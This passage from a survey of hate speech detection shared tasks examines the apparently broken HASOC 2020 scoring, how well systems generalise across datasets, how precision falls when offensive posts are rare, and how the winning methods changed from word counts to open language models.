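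The winners scored little better than guessing. The score of a system that guesses has a standard error of roughly two points on these test sets, and the best scores were 0.9 standard errors above 0.50 in English, 1.7 in Hindi and 1.1 in German. If two or three dozen systems guessed independently, the best of them would usually score higher than that.

The same systems had worked well a few weeks earlier on the public set, the labelled tweets released during the contest. The final ranking used a separate private set. *IIIT_DWD@HASOC 2020* (Mishra, Saumya and Kumar, 2020) describes the English winner, a recurrent neural network that scored 0.86 on the public set and 0.515 on the private set. The third-placed team used BERT and reports a similar fall, from 0.88 to 0.508 (Kumari and Singh, 2020, *AI_ML_NIT_Patna @HASOC 2020*). The table adds the Hindi winner (Raj, Srivastava and Saumya, 2020,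 *NSIT & IIITDWD@HASOC 2020*) and the team of Dowlagar and Mamidi. Each cell gives the public score followed by the private score.

| Team | English, binary | Hindi, binary | German, binary | English, four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 0.86, 0.515 | 0.67, 0.512 | 0.78, 0.502 | 0.55, 0.234 |
| Kumari and Singh | 0.88, 0.508 | 0.49, 0.456 | 0.76, 0.477 | 0.58, 0.230 |
| Raj and colleagues | 0.86, 0.488 | 0.67, 0.534 | 0.75, 0.492 | 0.54, 0.236 |
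| Dowlagar and Mamidi | 0.88, 0.502 | 0.64, 0.515 | 0.78, 0.505 | 0.54, 0.236 |

### What could have caused the collapse

Mandl and colleagues conclude that hate speech detection remains difficult, and that the low scores are "likely an effect of the different data sampling method". But the public and private tweets came from the same sampling and the same annotators, with almost the same mix of classes, and the English systems did better on the public tweets than the best system of 2019. New sampling might explain a gap between 2019 and 2020, but it cannot explain one between the public and private tweets of 2020, unless the organisers chose the private tweets in some other way that they did not describe.

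The private English tweets do not look hard either. The organisers labelled 287 of the 813 as profane. A filter that caught nine in ten of those and flagged nothing else would score about 0.80.

Careless labelling fails for a similar reason. If annotators get a share e of the labels wrong at random, a system with a true accuracy a will appear to have an accuracy of:

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

Label errors could lower the score from 0.88 to 0.50 only if half the labels were wrong, which would mean that they contained no information. The organisers, however, report 83 per cent agreement on the English binary labels, more than in 2021. Swapping the two labels would not explain the drop either, since it would have turned 0.88 into about 0.12.

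Nor is a very small private sample to blame, although the badly worded note on HASOC's page seemed to describe one. Even on only 122 English tweets, a system with 88 per cent accuracy would rarely have strayed more than six points from that figure, and certainly not in the company of every other team. Two of the scores on the page practically rule the idea out. On the full private sets, the macro F1 of a program that labels every tweet NOT would be:

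German: 393 / (526 + 393) = 0.4276

Hindi: 436 / (662 + 436) = 0.3971

TU Berlin scored 0.4276 in German, and the last-placed Hindi team scored 0.3971. Both teams evidently labelled all or nearly all the tweets NOT. The organisers must have used all the private tweets in these two languages, and their program must have calculated macro F1 correctly.

The models may also have run untrained, though the German scores suggest otherwise. The organisers meant to run each team's code on the private tweets, but in *Test Data Release* they told teams not to upload trained weights, the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned. The competition page, however, did allow a link to them. An untrained network guesses, with no information about how common each class is. If it split its answers evenly, it would average about 0.47 in German, where only a quarter of the tweets were harmful.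 Fifteen of the 25 German teams scored above 0.50, so their answers seem to have had roughly the right mix of classes, as one would expect from trained models.

The remaining possible explanation is that answers and labels were mismatched. If the organisers compared each system's answer for one tweet with the gold label of another, good systems would score close to 0.50 and 0.25 in every language. A system that always answered NOT would still get its correct score, because its answers are the same in any order. The rankings show both of these results.

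Any explanation of such a mismatch is guesswork. One simple possibility is that every upload contained a file of predictions for the public tweets. The public and private sets differed by at most one tweet in each language, with 814 and 813 tweets in English, 663 and 662 in Hindi, and 526 each in German. Comparing the uploaded files with the private labels row by row would therefore have produced plausible-looking numbers and perhaps no error message.

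The results forum shows that the scoring involved a good deal of manual work. In the thread *Final Results* (amitkumarjaiswal, 2020), several teams complained that their scores were missing, and the organiser replied that some files did not follow the format or had the column name of the wrong sub-task. One participant pointed out that his team's score was lower than on the earlier data and asked for the hidden tweets with their labels, but nobody in the thread answered the request. The organisers' tables also contain inconsistencies. The counts of hate speech, offence and profanity add up to the number of harmful tweets in the training data for all three languages, but not in the public or private sets for any of them. The private German set, for instance, has 133 harmful tweets but 152 in the three sub-classes. These mismatches make an error in the files more plausible, though they don't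 prove that answers and labels were misaligned.

Two facts fit this explanation less well. The winner of the four-class Hindi sub-task scored 0.3345, about five standard errors above chance, which a plain mismatch cannot produce. The runner-up scored 0.2667. The winning team also came last in the English binary sub-task with 0.161, about half of what a constant answer would earn, so something unusual may have happened to its files. The second fact is that the abstract of *IRIT-PREVISION AT HASOC 2020* reports a "self-computed" score of 0.497, which matches the IRIT-PREVISION team's official score to three decimals. If the team calculated it from labels the organisers supplied, the fault would have to be in the label file, not the organisers' scoring program.

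A mismatch is by far the most likely cause, but neither the overview nor the forum confirms it. Anyone with a saved set of private predictions and the right labels could settle the question in an afternoon. Until then, neither the 2020 scores nor the conclusions drawn from them can be relied on. Mandl and colleagues inferred from the close rankings that no technology had an advantage, and from the similar scores in three languages that pretrained models are promising for languages with few resources. Systems that all score at chance would produce both patterns. Two years later, *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2022* (2022) still listed recurrent networks as the best method of 2020 for Hindi and English.

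### Did the reruns of 2021 allow a better comparison?

Mandl and colleagues presented the 2021 English and Hindi tasks as reruns that allowed better comparison with the two earlier editions. They kept the label definitions, the two sub-tasks and the evaluation measure. Researchers could also combine the datasets, as some teams did for training.

Excluding the official 2020 results leaves only two scores for each language. English rose from 0.79 to 0.83, and Hindi fell from 0.81 to 0.78. If the scores measured progress, systems would have got better in English and worse in Hindi over two years in which everyone had access to better multilingual models.

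Class proportions alone could account for part of the English rise. A system that recognises 80 per cent of harmful posts and 85 per cent of harmless ones would have a macro F1 of 0.80 on the 2019 test set, where a quarter of the posts were harmful. The same system would score 0.81 on the 2021 set, where 62 per cent were harmful. It would gain over a point without changing, out of a total rise of about four.

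The kinds of post in the harmful class may matter more. The public scores for 2020 are a usable, though unofficial, substitute, and with them the best reported English scores are 0.79 in 2019, about 0.90 in 2020 and 0.83 in 2021. The share of profanity among harmful test posts also rose and then fell, from 32 per cent to about 70 and then 47. This is plausible because swearing is the easiest kind of harmful content to detect, but three years are very little evidence. Hindi does not fit the pattern between 2020 and 2021, when profanity stayed at around 15 per cent of harmful test posts.

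The topics changed as well. In 2021 the training and test tweets came from the same few weeks and the same hashtags, so a system could benefit from learning how people argued about vaccines or the West Bengal election. That knowledge would not have helped with the 2019 tweets. The reruns gave researchers a second and third dataset in English and Hindi, which are useful for testing how well systems transfer, but researchers cannot tell from a higher score in a later year whether the systems were better or the tweets were easier.

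### Threads, new languages and memes

After 2021 the organisers largely stopped repeating the same tasks. They had already added a side track on Tamil and Malayalam in 2020, mostly using YouTube comments, and a task in 2021 on conversations in code-mixed text, in which writers switch between languages, often within a sentence.

| Edition | Languages | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Hindi mixed with English; German | Hate speech in conversation threads |
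| 2022 | Marathi | Offensive tweets, with OLID's three levels of labels |
| 2023 | Sinhala, Gujarati, Assamese, Bengali, Bodo | Harmful or harmless posts |
| 2023 | Hindi mixed with English | Hate speech in conversation threads |
| 2023 | English | Marking the hateful words in a tweet |
| 2024 | English, Bengali | Hate speech identification |
| 2025 | Bengali, Hindi, Gujarati, Bodo | Memes, with four labels each |

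When posts are labelled in threads, a reply's label can depend on the posts above it. A reply of "well said" is harmless by itself, but under a hateful tweet it endorses the hate, and the organisers wanted systems to catch that. The same words can therefore have different labels in different threads, and a system that reads only the reply must get some of them wrong. Scores on threads are not comparable with scores from the earlier editions, even in the same language.

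Marathi comes closest to a continuous series. Its best score rose from 0.91 in 2021 to 0.97 in 2022, and the 2022 dataset extended the 2021 one. But the test tweets were different, and the number of teams fell from 25 to 10. No system was scored on both test sets, so the gain could come from better methods or from easier tweets.

Bengali was part of all three editions from 2023 to 2025, but its task changed from posts to memes, as did the Gujarati and Bodo tasks.

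For speakers of these languages, a first dataset is far more useful than a third comparable score in English. Bodo has perhaps a million and a half speakers, most of them in the Indian state of Assam, and no one can measure whether detection in Bodo is improving until someone has labelled Bodo posts. Sometimes the organisers can build on existing data. For Sinhala, HASOC (2023) based its training set on an existing collection of 10,000 tweets and added a contest. New data is also useful in languages that already have some. Mandl and colleagues point out that the topics of hate speech change, and that researchers can't easily see the bias of a dataset until they have another to compare it with.

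However, that argument is a reason not to move on too quickly. The three English HASOC datasets for the binary task show how much a score can depend on how organisers choose the tweets. When a language has only one dataset, nobody knows whether other tweets would have raised or lowered the score by ten points. Developers are most likely to take that one score on trust for the languages with the fewest resources.

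HASOC's stated purpose is to create test collections, and by that standard the organisers were right to put new languages ahead of comparable yearly scores. They could still have kept some continuity with very little effort by training the same simple program, such as Bestgen's logistic regression, on every new text dataset and publishing its score beside the ranking. If that program had scored above 0.8 on the public English tweets and 0.5 on the private ones in 2020, the organisers would have known that something was wrong before they published the ranking.

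## Performance outside the task's own data

A system from OffensEval or HASOC is useful to a moderator only if it works on posts that the organisers did not select. Its official score is weak evidence of that, because organisers usually collect the test texts in the same way as the training texts. For better evidence, researchers have tested systems on other people's datasets, short sentences written to test one ability at a time, and random samples of real posts.

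### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In 2021, Paula Fortuna, who had helped rebuild the 2017 hate speech classifier for SemEval, published a large cross-dataset study with other colleagues. They trained four kinds of model, from a support vector machine to BERT, on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. BERT and ALBERT tended to do best on unfamiliar data. Models generalised better across datasets for broad labels such as "toxic" or "offensive" than for "hate speech", which dataset creators define in more varied ways. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews the study together with similar work.

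Mandl and colleagues report that changing the dataset could lower performance in this study by over 30 per cent, but they don't specify whether they mean a relative fall or percentage points. A relative fall of 30 per cent would take a score of 0.80 to 0.56, and a fall of 30 percentage points would take it to 0.50. Both scores are close to guessing when there are two classes of similar size.

Some pairs of datasets produce a smaller drop. In another study in the review, BERT lost between 2 and 30 points of macro F1 across four datasets, and models trained on OLID did well on another broad collection of abusive tweets. A model trained on a relabelled version of OLID even beat one trained on HatEval when both were tested on HatEval, whose training tweets were misleading.

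Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, trace much of the problem to how dataset creators find their posts. They reduced the labels in six datasets to "abuse" and "no abuse" and trained a FastText classifier on each dataset. The creators of three datasets had started with a random sample and then raised the share of abuse, for instance by adding comments from blocked users. The creators of the other three had searched for topics or words that attract abuse. The last column of the table gives each classifier's average score on the five datasets it was not trained on.

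| Training data | How the creators found posts | Abusive posts containing a known abusive word | Macro F1, same dataset | Macro F1, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | Random, then boosted | 77% | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Founta (Twitter) | Random, then boosted | 76% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Razavi (mixed) | Random, then boosted | 65% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Warner (mixed) | By topic | 51% | 0.72 | 0.55 |
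| Waseem (Twitter) | By topic | 44% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | By topic | 33% | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The Waseem dataset had the largest drop, 22 points. Many of its sexist tweets complain about women who commentate on football, so "football" and "commentator" became two of the best signs of abuse. Wiegand and colleagues ran the classifier on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70 per cent as abusive, although at most 5 per cent were. Two accounts wrote more than 70 per cent of the dataset's sexist tweets and one wrote 99 per cent of the racist ones, so a system could also score well by recognising a few people's style.

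The six datasets come from different websites, so it is hard to separate the effect of sampling from that of the source. But a change of website does not always lower scores much. The classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored 0.86 on the Founta tweets, probably because people use the same swear words on both sites. No classifier trained on one of the three topic-based datasets scored above 0.62 on either of the other two.

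OLID's keyword searches and HASOC's hashtags are closer to the topic-based method. However, a change of topic alone may do less harm. In *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz trained systems on hate speech in tweets about some topics and tested them on tweets about another. On average, the systems kept 96 per cent of their performance in English and 92 per cent in Turkish. All the tweets came from one collection, so the larger drops elsewhere may be due more to differences in sampling and labelling than to topic.

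### Leaving one dataset out

Language models make it practical to train on dozens of datasets at once. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) combined 36 English datasets with different labels into one set of over 600,000 questions and answers. They used it to train a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open language model. For each of nine datasets, they then trained the model again without that dataset's training data and tested it on that dataset. The table gives macro F1 for the main sub-task of three competitions.

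| Test | Qwen3, no training on abuse data | Trained without this dataset | Trained on all datasets | GPT-5 mini, prompted | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval 2020 | 0.808 | 0.888 | 0.928 | 0.897 | 0.920 |
| HASOC 2019 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.767 | 0.727 | 0.795 |
| HatEval 2019 | 0.581 | 0.525 | 0.568 | 0.668 | 0.708 |

Leaving the dataset out of training lowered scores by four to six points, much less than the typical drop in the FastText experiment. Training on many datasets seems to make a model less sensitive to the peculiarities of any one of them. Most of the 2020 OffensEval tweets were easy, so the result on that task is less impressive than it looks. On HASOC and HatEval, training on all the other datasets gave slightly worse results than no training at all.

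The losses were larger when the labels differed. Across all 17 tests, which include finer labels and tasks such as rewriting rude sentences, the average score fell from 0.703 to 0.564. In HatEval's second sub-task, the score fell from 0.800 to 0.293. That sub-task includes judging whether a tweet targets an individual, and Edman and colleagues note that other datasets also count groups as targets.

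They also think Qwen3 had very likely seen many of the tweets before, since most came from public social media, and they can't rule out that it had seen labels. If it had, even a dataset they left out of training was not entirely new to the model.

### HateCheck and its short test cases

A cross-dataset score can show that a system fails without showing why. To help find the reasons, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short English test cases divided into 29 tests. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hate in different forms, such as threats, slurs or deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants".

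The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the four systems tested. BERT had been trained on a set of hateful and offensive tweets. Perspective is a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, and SiftNinja was a commercial moderation product.

| Test | Right answer | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with swearing | Hateful | 83 | 100 | 1 |
| Harmless swearing | Not hateful | 99 | 98 | 100 |
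| Slur used as an insult | Hateful | 60 | 66 | 50 |
| Slur reclaimed by its targets | Not hateful | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Not hateful | 13 | 4 | 96 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 27 | 16 | 80 |
| All 3,728 cases | | 63 | 77 | 33 |

BERT and Perspective could tell hateful swearing from harmless swearing, but they usually flagged sentences that negated or quoted hate. A moderator who relied on them would delete many posts by people arguing against hate. SiftNinja classified 96 per cent of the negated sentences correctly, but it flagged only 9 per cent of their hateful counterparts, so its high score doesn't show that it understood negation.

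BERT's total is also worse than it seems, because 69 per cent of the cases in HateCheck are hateful and a program that flagged everything would score higher. HateCheck includes sets of sentences, some hateful and some harmless, that differ only in the group they name. BERT misclassified 65 per cent of these sentences when the group was women, and between 26 and 31 per cent for each of the other six groups. The same model's macro F1 of 0.71 on its own test set did not reflect this difference.

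Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual HateCheck*, extended the tests to ten more languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin, with 36,582 cases in all. They left out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. They trained a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets, taking the Spanish ones from HatEval. Its macro F1 in Spanish was 0.85 on tweets held back from the training data and 0.70 on the new cases. On negated hate, its accuracy ranged from 10 per cent in Hindi to 44 per cent in Mandarin, neither of which was in its training data. Accuracy was only 19 per cent in Portuguese, even though the training data included Portuguese tweets.

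The 2026 model from Edman and colleagues has almost the opposite weakness. On the multilingual cases, it was nearly perfect on harmless sentences but much worse on slurs, especially in Arabic and Hindi. Edman and colleagues suggest that the underlying model was pretrained on more harmless text. It may also be less likely to flag text in languages other than English, which would raise its score on negation and quotation for the same reason as SiftNinja's. Full training on their English data made the model worse on these cases than Qwen3 without it, while training on only 1,000 examples from each dataset generally made it better.

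Passing HateCheck is weaker evidence than failing it because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, a good result shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. The test sentences are about nine words long and have no surrounding conversation, and the researchers left out cases such as jokes, where people disagree about what is hateful. The tests also don't account for how often each kind of sentence occurs, which greatly affects how a filter performs in use.

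### Precision when offence is rare

Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of offensive posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. OffensEval's 2020 English test set had 1,090 offensive tweets and 2,807 others. The classifier would flag 981 of the offensive tweets and about 140 of the others, so its precision would be 981 / 1,121, or about 87 per cent. Its macro F1 would be 0.92, as high as the winner's.

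Now suppose that it runs on 10,000 posts of which 1 per cent are offensive. It catches 90 of the 100 offensive posts and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. Precision is 90 / 585, or about 15 per cent, although the classifier makes errors at exactly the same rates as before. In general, if π is the prevalence:

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

To keep its precision at 87 per cent when prevalence is 1 per cent, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.13 per cent of harmless posts, or one in 770.

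The prevalence of offensive posts can also change which system is better. The table adds a more cautious classifier, which catches 70 per cent of offensive posts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

| Classifier | Macro F1 at 28% | Macro F1 at 1% | Precision at 28% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 0.92 | 0.62 | 87% | 15% |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 1% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 96% | 41% |

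The first classifier would win the shared task by more than four points and lose by 14 on the stream of posts. The difference may be easy to fix, because most classifiers give each post a score, and their owners can raise the score needed to flag a post. But shared-task organisers usually collect only the final labels, so they can't tell how a system would do with another threshold.

The calculation assumes that harmless posts are equally hard to recognise in both settings, which is unlikely. Keyword searches bring in harmless posts full of rude or political words. A classifier will make fewer mistakes on ordinary posts such as birthday greetings and football scores, so its false-positive rate in practice could be well below 5 per cent. The harmless tweets in OffensEval 2020, however, were mostly ones that earlier models had classified easily. Measuring the rate in practice would require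 a random sample of posts.

### A random day on Twitter

For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) built such a sample from all of the about 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. They drew 20,000 original tweets at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93 per cent of the tweets.

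On average, 0.7 per cent of the tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2 per cent in Kenya to 1.7 per cent in India. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country.

Tonneau and colleagues then tested Perspective, the most downloaded open hate speech classifiers and two small language models. They scored them by average precision, which suits classes of very unequal size. Each system ranks the tweets from most to least likely to be hateful, and the measure averages its precision over every cut-off, weighted by how many more hateful tweets each cut-off takes in. A perfect ranking scores 100 per cent, while a random one scores roughly the percentage of tweets that are hateful. The table gives the system that did best on the random tweets in each language, which was Perspective in every language except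 German.

| Language | Existing research datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| German | 64.3% | 97.2% | 19.3% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 94.6% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | – | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |
| English | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| Turkish | 31.4% | – | 6.5% |

Over all systems, languages and countries, the average score was 87.2 per cent on HateCheck, 40 per cent on research datasets and 9.4 per cent on the random tweets. Much of that fall occurs because hateful content is rarer in the tweets. Random ranking would score about 70 per cent on HateCheck, where most cases are hateful, and under 1 per cent on the tweets. The systems were still many times better than chance on the tweets, but no system in any language or country had both precision and recall above 50 per cent,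 and moderators have to deal with false alarms whatever their cause.

The errors match those found in the other kinds of test. On average, about a third of the 50 tweets that a system rated most hateful were offensive but not hateful. Others quoted or mentioned hate, as in HateCheck. The systems often missed hate against political groups, which made up 66 per cent of all hate in German but has received less attention from dataset creators. Some of these misses come from differing definitions, since HateCheck treats "Death to all capitalists" as not hateful, while the HateDay annotators counted "Greens are vermin" as hate.

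Performance was better where the targets researchers had studied matched the actual targets of hate, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples. Performance was not significantly related to the amount of labelled data. Twelve samples are few for such a comparison, but the result fits the finding that a dataset's topics can mislead a classifier.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that these systems should not delete posts automatically, and they estimate how much work human review would take. If moderators read the 10 per cent of tweets that a system rated most suspicious, they would find 70 to 90 per cent of the hateful tweets in most samples, but only 40 per cent in Turkish. For English, they would have to read 5.1 million tweets a day. About 0.4 per cent of English tweets are hateful, so even if moderators found 80 per cent of them, only one in 31 of the tweets they read would be hateful.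 Reading just 1 per cent of tweets would find 20 to 40 per cent of the hateful ones in most samples.

The figures for individual countries are uncertain, because samples such as Kenya's contained only 31 hateful tweets out of 20,000. The figures also cover only one day on one platform, and systems available in August 2024. The two language models had eight billion parameters each, which was small even then, and current models may do much better. Platforms can also use information that the researchers lacked, such as a user's history and other users' reports.

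### Why organisers enrich their samples

Organisers of shared tasks have a good reason not to use random test sets, which need far more annotation to measure recall precisely. If 1 per cent of tweets were offensive, a random test set of 3,897 would contain about 39 offensive ones. A measured recall of 90 per cent would then have a standard error of nearly five percentage points, too large to separate most of the teams. To find 1,090 offensive tweets, annotators would have to read about 109,000. HateDay needed about 720,000 individual judgements and had funding from the World Bank, the British government and the Gates Foundation.

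OffensEval's organisers searched for offensive content in most of the languages used in 2020. Zampieri and colleagues describe a method for Arabic that does not depend on rude words. The organisers kept only tweets that used a particle for addressing someone at least twice, reasoning that insults usually address their target, and 20 per cent of the selected tweets were offensive. For Danish, they found half the comments using abusive terms as search words.

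The Turkish data are the exception. The organisers sampled more than 35,000 tweets evenly from Twitter's stream, filtered them only by a list of frequent Turkish words, and did not search for offensive tweets. In the test set, 20 per cent of tweets were offensive, far above the 0.1 to 3 per cent that Wiegand and colleagues cite as an estimate for abusive tweets in general. OLID's broad definition of offence may explain some of the difference, and a single annotator labelled most of the tweets.

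If a fifth of Turkish tweets are offensive in this sense, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would have a precision of 82 per cent. Low prevalence is a serious problem for finding hate speech but may be a mild one for finding rude language, so organisers should not apply the same correction to every task.

An enriched test set can show that one system recognises more of the selected offensive posts than another, or wrongly flags fewer of the selected harmless ones. With hundreds of offensive posts, it can also show which kinds of abuse a system misses. It can't show how common abuse is, what share of a filter's flags would be right on a platform, or how many moderators the platform would need. It also can't measure how much abuse a system misses among posts that the search method never found.

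Organisers could publish each system's recall and false-positive rate next to its macro F1, so that readers could work out precision for the prevalence in their own data. Organisers who keep every post that a search flags and a known share of the rest can also correct for their sampling. If they keep one in 20 of the unflagged posts, each of these should count 20 times in the score, although the score would be less certain if it depended on a few heavily weighted posts.

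Measuring precision directly takes less labelling than a whole random sample, because annotators need to read only the posts that a system flags. In the example with 1 per cent prevalence, they would read 585 posts instead of 10,000. Organisers would need a separate set to measure recall, and they would have to label more posts for every system whose flags differed, but they could limit the extra labelling to the top few teams after the ranking.

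## What the winning systems show about progress

The top-ranked methods have changed almost completely since 2019. All teams in an edition classify the same texts, so a ranking can show that a new method beat the older ones entered alongside it, even when its scores aren't comparable with the next year's.

### From word counts to pretrained transformers

Teams used three generations of methods in 2019. The oldest, such as the support vector machine, count the words and short phrases in a post and give each a weight. A recurrent network reads the words in order and keeps a running summary, so it can distinguish "not stupid, just rude" from "not rude, just stupid". BERT is a transformer, a kind of network that relates every word in a text to every other. Google had trained it to fill in missing words in a huge collection of text, so it had already learned a good deal about English before any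 team fine-tuned it (trained it further) on labelled tweets.

Three generations of models produced top systems in the 2019 shared tasks. NULI won OffensEval's sub-task A with BERT. Zampieri and colleagues recount in their 2023 retrospective that the winner of HatEval's English task fed numerical summaries of whole tweets to a support vector machine, and that the most successful HASOC systems used recurrent networks. BERT's record in OffensEval is more impressive than its single first place. Zampieri and colleagues estimate that about 12 teams used it in sub-task A, and seven of them finished in the top ten, where about one would be expected if the choice of model made no difference. The teams' skill may explain some of this, since skilled researchers are often the first to try a new model, and some teams that never described their systems may also have used BERT.

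By 2020 nearly every strong team used a pretrained transformer, and many combined several in an ensemble, averaging the models' probabilities or taking a majority vote. The team Galileo combined two sizes of XLM-RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on many languages, and came first in Turkish, second in English and Greek, and third in Arabic. Four high places are better evidence for a method than one narrow win, because luck on one test set does not carry over to another.

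The best HASOC systems of 2021 were again variants of BERT, often trained with extra data from a related language. In that year's task on conversations, the winners combined three multilingual transformers and gave each the earlier posts along with the tweet. But in 2022 an older method, logistic regression, won both tasks at TRAC, a series of competitions on aggression.

The retrospective is less reliable on individual winners. It credits a BERT system with winning sub-task B of OffensEval 2019, but Han and colleagues won it with their dictionary of offensive words. It also describes UHH-LT's winning 2020 entry in two different ways, and neither matches the team's account.

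### Further pretraining and multi-task learning in 2023

*SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition on sexism with 20,000 labelled comments from Reddit and Gab, a site popular with the far right. Systems had to decide whether a comment was sexist and, if so, which of four categories (threats, derogation, subtler animosity, or prejudiced discussion) and which of 11 finer types it belonged to. The test set had 4,000 comments, 970 of them sexist.

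The organisers also released two million unlabelled comments from the same two sites. Many leading teams used them for further pretraining, as UHH-LT had done with SOLID's tweets, so their models learned the sites' slang before training on labelled data. Several also used multi-task learning, in which one network is trained on related tasks together. The tasks shared inner layers but had separate outputs, so that what the network learned for one could help with another.

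| System | Sexist or not | Four categories | 11 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 0.431 | 0.159 | 0.032 |
| XGBoost, using word counts | 0.493 | 0.230 | 0.088 |
| DistilBERT | 0.762 | 0.553 | 0.294 |
| DeBERTa | 0.824 | 0.479 | 0.152 |
| DeBERTa with further pretraining | 0.824 | 0.593 | 0.317 |
| Best entry | 0.875 | 0.733 | 0.561 |

The XGBoost baseline was surprisingly weak, which makes the gap between word counts and transformers look larger. It scored no better than guessing labels at random in the right proportions, whereas Bestgen's logistic regression reached 0.764 on HASOC's English tweets in 2021.

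Kirk and colleagues conclude that further pretraining was effective, but their baselines support this only in part. Further pretraining raised DeBERTa's macro F1 by 11 points on the four categories and 17 on the 11 types, but not at all on the binary task. It changed DistilBERT's scores by only about two points, and lowered one of them. The team FiRC-NLP didn't use further pretraining on the binary task and finished 0.0006 behind the winner. Further pretraining probably helps most when labelled examples are scarce, as they were for the rarest of the 11 types, which had only 47 in the training data.

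JUAGE, the winner on the four categories, used prompt tuning with PaLM, a large Google language model. The team left the model unchanged and learned only a set of numbers to place before each comment, which work like a written instruction. JUAGE led by 1.1 points on 970 comments, too small a lead to show that its method was better.

The ten best systems all got the same 162 comments wrong in the binary task. The winner's macro F1 implies that it made at most about 500 errors, so at least about a third of its errors were common to all ten systems. Two organisers reread 100 of the 162 comments and decided that 24 had the wrong label. Among the other 76, the systems missed 52 sexist comments, many of them jokes, irony or backhanded compliments, and wrongly flagged 24 harmless ones, including complaints about how men treat women. Combining the ten systems would not have corrected any of these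 errors.

### POLAR and the move to open language models

POLAR, the 2026 task on polarised posts, had 110,656 texts in 22 languages from seven language families. The official results include 67 teams. SemEval's overview reports over 1,000 participants, but that figure is the sum of registrations for three competitions, and 41 per cent of the teams entered all three.

UTokyo Tsuruoka Lab had the most first places for detecting polarisation, in eight of the 22 languages, and for identifying its type, in seven. It fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, an open Google language model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Adjusting all of them takes a great deal of memory, so the team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large table of parameters W as it is and learns a small correction:

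W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. B has 4,000 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,000 columns. With r = 32, the value Edman and colleagues chose for their Qwen3 model, B and A together hold 256,000 numbers, or 1.6 per cent as many as W. UTokyo also trained its model to read the text once and answer with a single label token (a word or part of a word) instead of writing a longer answer.

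NYCU-NLP combined three open language models of 14 to 27 billion parameters and finished in the top three 38 times across the three tasks, more often than any other team. But the newest and largest models did not win everywhere. SMASH used an ensemble of much smaller BERT-type models and took the most first places for identifying how a text expresses polarisation, leading in nine of 18 languages.

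SMASH and most other teams also tuned the threshold, the probability at which a system assigns a label, separately for each language or label. This can raise macro F1 considerably without making a model better at telling polarised texts from others. A threshold that suits a test set in which half the texts are polarised will probably be wrong for a platform where few are.

The table gives macro F1 for detecting polarisation in nine of the languages. The baseline is LaBSE, a small multilingual model that the organisers fine-tuned for each language. The last column shows the highest score by any team in each language, so it overstates how well the field did overall.

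| Language | Baseline | Gemma 3 (27B), prompted | Qwen3 (32B), fine-tuned | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.864 | 0.921 | 0.924 | 0.932 |
| Nepali | 0.883 | 0.918 | 0.892 | 0.924 |
| Burmese | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.891 |
| Polish | 0.773 | 0.843 | 0.816 | 0.843 |
| Hausa | 0.821 | 0.472 | 0.740 | 0.834 |
| English | 0.773 | 0.810 | 0.806 | 0.825 |
| Khmer | 0.737 | 0.665 | 0.629 | 0.774 |
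| German | 0.686 | 0.732 | 0.740 | 0.761 |
| Italian | 0.564 | 0.346 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| Average, all 22 languages | about 0.78 | 0.762 | 0.793 | about 0.835 |

The best score was above 0.8 in most languages but clearly lower in Khmer, German and Italian. The overview's text also lists Burmese among the low-scoring languages, which must be a mistake, since its own table gives 0.891 and two teams report scores of nearly 0.88. Agreement among the Burmese annotators was very low, so this is another case where low agreement did not lead to low scores.

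The Italian results don't fit the organisers' suspicion that models lack local knowledge. UTokyo ranked 25th at detecting polarisation in Italian but first at identifying its type, which should require more local knowledge.

Scores for the finer labels were much lower than for detection. In English, the best entry scored 0.825 for detecting polarisation, 0.532 for identifying its type and 0.511 for identifying how a text expresses it. A moderator who needs to know why a system flagged a post would therefore get much less help than one who only needs the post flagged.

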